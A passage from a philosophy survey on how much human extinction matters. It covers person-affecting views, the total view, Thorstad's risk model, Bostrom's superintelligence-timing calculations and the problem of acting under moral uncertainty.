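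Suppose 100 billion people will live, each with a life that is either slightly good (+1) or slightly bad (−1). If, starting from an even split, turning one good life bad is enough to stop the future being better than extinction, then humanity's value is at most the difference between one slightly good life and one slightly bad one, which is negligible. If humanity's value is 10 billion units instead, survival remains better until 55 billion lives are bad and 45 billion are good. But it is hard to see what could justify 10 billion rather than 5 billion or 20 billion. Frick could say that survival and extinction are incommensurate over some range of cases, but he would then have to say where the range ends, and Fanciullo thinks any answer would be just as arbitrary.

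Fanciullo concedes that he has not shown these views to be false, as there may be a correct weight that nobody knows how to find. The same complaint applies to most choices between different goods. Nobody can say exactly how much pain it would be worth enduring to save a cathedral, or how much joy makes up for a year of grief, and Fanciullo's own view needs judgements of the second kind before it can give a life a number. Still, Frick's argument doesn't estimate what humanity's survival is worth, which limits its use to anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction. Because Frick does not count happy lives in a future's favour, humanity's value has to make up for misery from the first bad life onwards, unless the neutral lives cancel it.

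### Projects that need a future

Samuel Scheffler connects extinction with the interests of people who already exist. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he argues that many ordinary activities have value for us only because we expect others to live after us and to value similar things. If people learned that humanity was about to end, much of what they do would seem to matter less. James Lenman had earlier compared the dismay we would feel at this news with that of someone who planned to have children and learns that they cannot.

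This loss falls on particular people, so a person-affecting theorist can count it. It may even arise in Glover's case. If our projects need an actual future, not just our belief in one, the people who take the drug lose something even though they do not mind.

Frick replies that this concern fades with distance. Someone working on a cure for a disease needs successors for decades or perhaps centuries, but the project hardly depends on whether humanity is still around in a million years. Handfield similarly argues that if people gave up philosophy soon after a philosopher's death, this would threaten that philosopher's projects much more than Plato's. Scheffler's argument therefore gives us a strong reason to prevent extinction in the near future, but little reason to care whether it happens in 10,000 years or 100,000.

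Later generations will have projects too, and Handfield models how this reason passes from one to the next. If humanity lasts for n generations, the welfare of generation i is

wᵢ(n) = pᵢ + sᵢ(n),

where pᵢ stands for the goods that the generation produces and enjoys itself, and sᵢ(n) for the goods it gets when later generations carry on its projects. Suppose each generation has 10 units of its own and gets 5 more if another follows. Three generations then have 15, 15 and 10, while four have 15, 15, 15 and 10. Adding the fourth benefits the third and makes nobody worse off. Lenman observes that some generation has to be the last, so from an impersonal standpoint the date makes no obvious difference. But whichever generation is due to be the last has a reason to put off the end.

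This reason can lead to terrible choices. If the next generation would have −20 units of its own, the present one would still gain 5 by creating it. Handfield thinks a conflict like this is almost certain if humanity survives long enough, because the Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable and, much later, rising entropy will leave nowhere pleasant to live. In a second book, in 2018, Scheffler argued that, besides our projects, the value of humanity itself gives us reason to extend the chain of generations, which brings him close to Frick.

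### Debts to the past

In 2020 Patrick Kaczmarek and S. J. Beard proposed that extinction would wrong people who are already dead. Many of those people made sacrifices for the long-term future, and their sacrifices would be less worthwhile if humanity died out. In Kaczmarek and Beard's example, Michael gives part of his liver to a stranger, Jeff, which shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Jeff seems to have wronged Michael by wasting his sacrifice.

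In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021), Finneron-Burns responds that wasting a gift betrays no one's trust unless the two sides had an agreement. If someone gives their neighbours a million dollars, hoping they will start a college fund, the neighbours break no promise by spending it on a new kitchen. Kaczmarek and Beard reply in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?* that the neighbours do betray the giver's trust, but may be justified because the college fund would require a sacrifice from them. In their view, sacrifices can be more or less worthwhile, and our duty to make the most of them depends partly on how much we would have to give up.

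Finneron-Burns also objects that the argument assumes people benefit from coming into existence. Kaczmarek and Beard admit this but say that the duty is owed only to the dead, whose sacrifices achieve more if future people have good lives. They add that we are grateful to those who prevented a nuclear war in the Cold War, although many of us would never have been born if it had happened and so are no better off for its prevention. If the duty exists, its strength depends on what past people gave up, and a future ten times longer would not require ten times the sacrifice from us.

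### Complaints from possible people

In her earlier work on contractualism, Finneron-Burns accepted only harms to existing people as reasons against extinction, not the loss of civilisation or future lives. She uses T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, which does not allow impersonal values as grounds for rejecting a principle. The end of civilisation therefore counts only through its effects on individuals, as would Frick's final value.

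She argues that if we follow a principle that permits us not to create someone, that person never exists and so bears no burden from it. Nobody can then demand a justification. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that people have an interest in receiving benefits as well as in avoiding burdens. Following Parfit's last work, they count a good life as a noncomparative benefit, as McMahan does. A contractualist could then say that we owe possible people some justification for withholding a good life from them.

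Finneron-Burns worries that this would make almost everything wrong, since nearly any act prevents someone from existing. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that a claim to exist can be weaker than an existing person's claim to be better off. They think only that contractualism leaves the choice open, not that their argument would force a contractualist to change her mind. But a contractualist who accepts their proposal gives up the person-affecting view, because she then has a reason to create people whose lives would be good. If she keeps the person-affecting view, she can adopt Roberts's thesis that a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists in that outcome.

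### What has to survive

Frick ends his paper with a world in which each generation dies and vanishes without trace before the next is born. *Homo sapiens* survives, but history, cultural traditions and the ties between parents and children do not, and Frick thinks that much of what makes humanity valuable is lost with them. Finneron-Burns adds cases in which she thinks humanity ends although humans remain. In one, a catastrophe leaves so few people that they can barely sustain themselves and never rebuild. In another, a virus removes everyone's ability to reason. In a third, everyone lives a wretched life.

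These cases suggest that people care more about what humans can do, and perhaps how well they live, than about the species. If so, humanity could survive without any humans. Mogensen imagines a future with no human organisms but billions of minds running on computers, originally copied from human brains. These minds have much the same psychology as ours and virtual bodies like ours. Many of us would regard this as very different from extinction. Nick Bostrom, who defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, would count it as survival, and Toby Ord would include any new kinds of moral agents we create. Derek Shiller goes further, arguing that if artificial minds would have much better lives than ours, we should engineer our own extinction to free resources for them.

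Finneron-Burns rejects such replacements. She defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, and thinks that a world of intelligent machines without humans would be no better than human extinction. She explains why bodies matter with Bernard Williams's idea that something can matter to us even if it does not matter from the point of view of the universe. We feel a kinship with our own kind. But including flourishing in the definition implies that if a tyranny made everyone wretched for a century and then collapsed, humanity would have ended and begun again. It seems more natural to say that humanity survived in a terrible state.

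What has to survive depends on why we want humanity to continue. A conservative like Cohen will want future people to resemble us in mind and body, and may regard very alien descendants as a loss even if they are happier. Scheffler's argument requires successors who carry on our projects, and Handfield thinks cultural continuity matters more for this than biological species. Mogensen describes a third concern, about the values that will govern the future. Someone with this concern could welcome descendants quite unlike us, provided they became so for good reasons. These differences matter less for a catastrophe in the near future, because the end of *Homo sapiens* would then probably also end human culture and values.

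## What each view implies for reducing extinction risk

Nearly every view implies that a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people now alive is bad, but the views differ on how much we should give up to prevent it and which other good causes should come first.

Suppose a government can cut the risk of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On any view, this saves 8 million present lives in expectation. The table compares this policy with three others, counting each death and each unlived life as a loss of one unit. Suppose also, as before, that 100 billion happy people will live if humanity survives, that the survivors of a 99% catastrophe are certain to rebuild, and that the disease programme does not affect how many people live later.

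| Policy | Gain if only present people count (millions) | Gain on the total view (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 points | 8 | 108 |
| Cut the risk of a 99% catastrophe by 0.1 points | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| Save 10 million people from a disease | 10 | 10 |
| Cut the risk of painless universal sterility by 0.1 points | 0 | 100 |

Someone who counts only present people should choose the disease programme and see almost no difference in value between preventing extinction and preventing a catastrophe that kills 99% of people. On the total view, preventing extinction is almost fourteen times as valuable as preventing that catastrophe.

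On an averaging view, which ranks outcomes by average welfare, survival is good only if it raises the average. If 100 billion people have lived so far with an average welfare of 1, another 100 billion with a welfare of 3 would raise the average to 2. If those future people instead had a welfare of 0.5, the average would fall to 0.75, so extinction would be better even though all the lost lives would have been worth living.

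### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

The total view can require enormous sacrifices to reduce extinction risk. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, mentions a possible future of 10¹⁶ people. If those lives are good, a one-in-a-million chance of securing them might be worth as much as the welfare of everyone now alive. A government that acted on this calculation would impoverish its citizens to reduce the risk slightly.

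Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that democratic governments therefore cannot use this reasoning to guide their policy. They also think that governments don't need it, because standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes, even if it ignores foreigners and future generations. For example, suppose a country has 330 million people and its government will pay $10 million to prevent one death. Reducing the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save 330,000 of its citizens in expectation, which is worth $3.3 trillion.

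Cost-benefit analysis and the total view imply different policies once the cheap ways of saving present lives run out. For example, a bunker might let 10,000 people survive and rebuild after a catastrophe that has a 0.1% chance of happening. It would save ten present lives in expectation, so under cost-benefit analysis the same government should pay at most $100 million for it. On the total view, the bunker would also secure 100 million future lives in expectation. Shulman and Thornley would let governments spend somewhat more than the standard analysis justifies by adding whatever citizens are willing to pay out of concern for future generations. This keeps the cost within limits voters accept, but it makes the weight of future people depend on how much present people happen to care about them.

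### Thorstad's model

Even on the total view, extinction risk might not be the top priority. The 100 billion future lives in the table assume that humanity, having survived this century, will also survive later ones. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, examines what happens without that assumption. In his simplest model, which he takes from Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, each century of human existence has the same value v and carries the same risk of extinction r. Humanity survives the first i centuries with probability (1 − r)ⁱ, so the expected value of the future is

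V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose we remove a fraction f of this century's risk and leave later risks as they are. If humanity survives this century, it gets the value of this century plus the expected value of the rest, or v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r. We have raised the probability of getting this by fr, so the gain is

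fr × v/r = fv.

The risk r cancels out. When r is high, there is more risk to remove this century, but humanity is also more likely to go extinct later. Halving a 20% risk is therefore worth the same as halving a 2% risk, and removing all of this century's risk adds only one century's worth of value.

A cut of a given number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is high. A cut of d points gains dv/r, which is 1/r times the benefit within the present century. If every century contains 8 billion lives of equal value, the government's cut of 0.1 points is worth 40 million lives when the risk is 20% per century, five times the benefit to present people. When the risk is 0.1%, the same cut is worth 8 billion lives. Thorstad shows that high risk still makes prevention less valuable if later centuries are more valuable than this one. If the value of a century grows with the square of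 its distance from now, removing a tenth of this century's risk gains 4.5v at a 20% risk and 49,950v at 0.2%.

Defenders of the total view can reply that the risk will fall. Carl Sagan thought that civilisations pass through a "time of perils" after they invent dangerous technologies and before they learn to control them. Suppose the risk is r for N centuries and then drops for good to a much lower level. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk now raises the chance of reaching safety by fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹, and a safe future can be worth thousands of centuries. With r at 20%, the gain from removing a tenth of this century's risk is:

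- 160v if the danger lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.01% per century;
- 3v if the danger lasts twenty centuries and the later risk is 0.01%;
- 1.6v if the danger lasts two centuries and the later risk is 1%.

Thorstad doubts that the danger will be so short and the later risk so low. If new technology has made the present dangerous, more powerful technology may make the future more dangerous still. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids, but Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes over the next century at one in ten thousand, out of a total of one in six. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety, since extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad replies that in Aschenbrenner's model the danger comes from consumption, whereas most of the feared risks come from technology. He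 adds that countries tend to underfund protection that mostly benefits others. He leaves aside the possibility that AI could end the danger by putting civilisation under a single power able to manage the risks.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, replies that lasting safety need not be likely. It treats as reasonable a 5% or 10% probability that something, such as a benign world power of this kind, will ensure humanity's long-term survival. A 10% probability of the most favourable of the three cases above yields 16v, compared with 0.1v if the risk stays constant. That case would add less than 0.1v only if its probability were below about one in 1,600. Thorstad's model is a good reason not to assume that preventing extinction has astronomical value, but concluding that the value is small requires great confidence that the risk will stay constant.

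### The asymmetry under uncertainty

Philosophers usually state the asymmetry for cases where we know who will exist and how well they will live, but policies on extinction change probabilities. Thomas proposes three principles that turn any choice between two risky options into a choice without risk. One lets us swap what a person would get in two equally likely states of the world, as long as we make the same swap for both options. Another lets us swap what two people would get within a state. The third lets us multiply the population without changing the pattern of interests.

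These principles determine what we should do under risk once we have decided what to do without it. Someone who maximises total welfare should maximise expected total welfare. Someone who maximises average welfare should compare options by their expected total welfare divided by the expected number of people, which can differ from expected average welfare.

Versions of the asymmetry differ over costs to existing people. On what Thomas calls hard views, we should not create happy people if doing so makes existing people worse off. On soft views we may do so, but do not have to. Thomas works out a view that is hard and also wide, so that it usually requires us to improve future lives even when this changes who will live. In a choice without risk, this view adds up three things:

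- the change in welfare for people who exist whichever option we choose;
- the change in welfare for the other people, up to the number who exist in the smaller population;
- the welfare of the surplus people in the larger population, but only if their lives would be bad.

When outcomes are uncertain, expected numbers and expected welfare replace the actual ones. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20%, a policy cuts it by 0.1 percentage points, and 100 billion future people will exist if humanity survives. The policy then raises the expected number of future people from 80 billion to 80.1 billion. Assume that it changes who these people are but not their average welfare. If that average is +1, the surplus 100 million lives count for nothing, and the policy's value is the 8 million present lives it saves in expectation. If the average is −1, the surplus counts as a loss of 100 million units,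 and it would be better not to reduce the risk. Because the surplus counts as a whole on this view, a few miserable lives among many happy ones do not make survival bad, whereas in Holtug's argument they do.

A policy that leaves the risk at 20% but raises average future welfare from 1 to 1.01 gains 800 million units on the same view, a hundred times as much as the cut in extinction risk. So the distant future still matters under the asymmetry. Thomas concludes that many versions of it would require the present generation to make sacrifices to improve future lives, and that a great many would support efforts to make bad future lives fewer and less severe. On soft views, the happiness of future people could also justify a sacrifice to prevent extinction, but would not require it.

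### Superintelligence and existing people

The views disagree most in practice when the same act could either kill everyone or greatly benefit people now alive. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers the launch of AI systems far more capable than humans. He thinks they could cure diseases and reverse ageing but might also cause human extinction. Since about 170,000 people already die every day, he compares the launch to risky surgery for a fatal condition rather than to Russian roulette.

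Bostrom counts only the interests of existing people, who have about 40 years left on average. If medicine kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching then lengthens expected life if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds when x is below about 97%. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit would be about 33%. Doubling the quality of life after the launch would raise the two limits to 98.6% and 66.7%.

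These limits compare launching now with never launching. People could also wait while researchers make the systems safer, but some of those now alive would die in the meantime. In Bostrom's basic timing model, existing people die at a rate of 2.5% a year before the launch and 0.07% after a successful one, and safety research lowers the risk from launching by a constant proportion each year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the fall in that risk outweighs the deaths during the delay. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk falls to about 19%. The best delay is therefore only eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and a little over nine years if it starts at 50%.

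In this model, caring less about the distant future usually justifies a longer delay, because centuries of extra life count for less. A longer delay also makes sense if ordinary medicine slows ageing. In more detailed versions, safety research advances fastest once researchers can study a system that is ready to launch. Bostrom therefore favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing, often for months or a few years. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as by driving the work into secret military programmes.

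The total view can support a much longer delay. Suppose that launching now carries a 20% risk of extinction and that waiting 50 years would halve that risk. On Bostrom's mortality figures, existing people can expect 1,120 more years each with a launch now but only about 390 if they wait. For 8 billion people, waiting reduces their total expected life by 5.8 trillion years. But if 100 billion later people would each live 1,400 years, waiting also adds 14 trillion expected years. Leaving aside people born during the delay, on the total view, waiting is better whenever more than about 42 billion such people would live later. Bostrom argued similarly in 2003 that, from an impersonal standpoint, even very long delays in technological development can be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk.

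In a note introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, Bostrom stresses that deciding which timeline is best overall would require considering other important factors. He told critics that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, but that it might be part of a more plausible view.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom finds this reservation inadequate because policymakers may act on the calculations and ignore the qualifications. He also thinks the calculations misrepresent existing people, many of whom care about future generations and would refuse to risk everyone's death for a chance of living to 1,000. Bostrom does consider concern for family, and suggests that concern for grandchildren, which favours delay, roughly balances concern for parents, which favours speed. But this leaves out concern for people not yet born. Haggstrom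 would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched a superintelligence.

Another objection draws on Parfit's comparison. Bostrom notes that x can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. His simple model therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people, with the rest living for 1,400 years. Few people would accept those certain deaths, and anyone who cares even slightly about humanity continuing should think the gamble worse, since it would probably leave no survivors. Bostrom answers that the model shows what would lengthen life expectancy, not which risks are acceptable, and that there may be reasons against killing people that do not apply to allowing technological progress.

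### Acting under moral uncertainty

Few people are certain which of these views is right. One proposal is to treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts, weighting an option's value under each view by the probability that the view is correct. The government in the earlier example can either cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points or save 10 million people from a disease. If it gives probability c to the total view and 1 − c to the view that only present people count, cutting the risk has an expected value of 8 + 100c million units, which is more than the disease programme's 10 million whenever c is above 2%.

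With 10¹⁶ future people, the threshold falls to one in five million. In 2017 Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord showed that this effect is general. As the number of lives at stake grows, maximising expected moral value tends to favour the same options as the total view, even for someone who thinks that view is improbable. Many philosophers consider it a fault that the method lets an unlikely theory determine the choice simply because the stakes would be enormous if the theory were true. Views on which future misery outweighs any amount of future happiness could determine the choice in the same way, but they would count against survival.

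The calculation also assumes that a unit of value on one view equals a unit on the other. Both views count the death of a present person as a loss, which suggests a common scale, but someone could instead scale each view so that the difference in value between its best and worst options is 1. A government that is 90% confident that only present people count would then choose the disease programme, because with two options this method selects the one preferred by the view the government is more confident in. Neither view provides a reason to prefer one scale to the other.

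Another method is to imagine a parliament in which each view has seats in proportion to its probability and the delegates bargain. Delegates for the total view might give up most of the health budget in return for money to prevent extinction. Delegates for the asymmetry might agree if some of that money went towards preventing miserable future lives. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that moral uncertainty also counts against treating the future's value as almost all or nothing, which strengthens the case for improving the future as well as securing it. But the result of the bargaining depends on its rules, and there is no agreed basis for choosing them. Some philosophers reject all such methods because they think what we ought to do depends on which moral view is true, even if we don't know which one that is.
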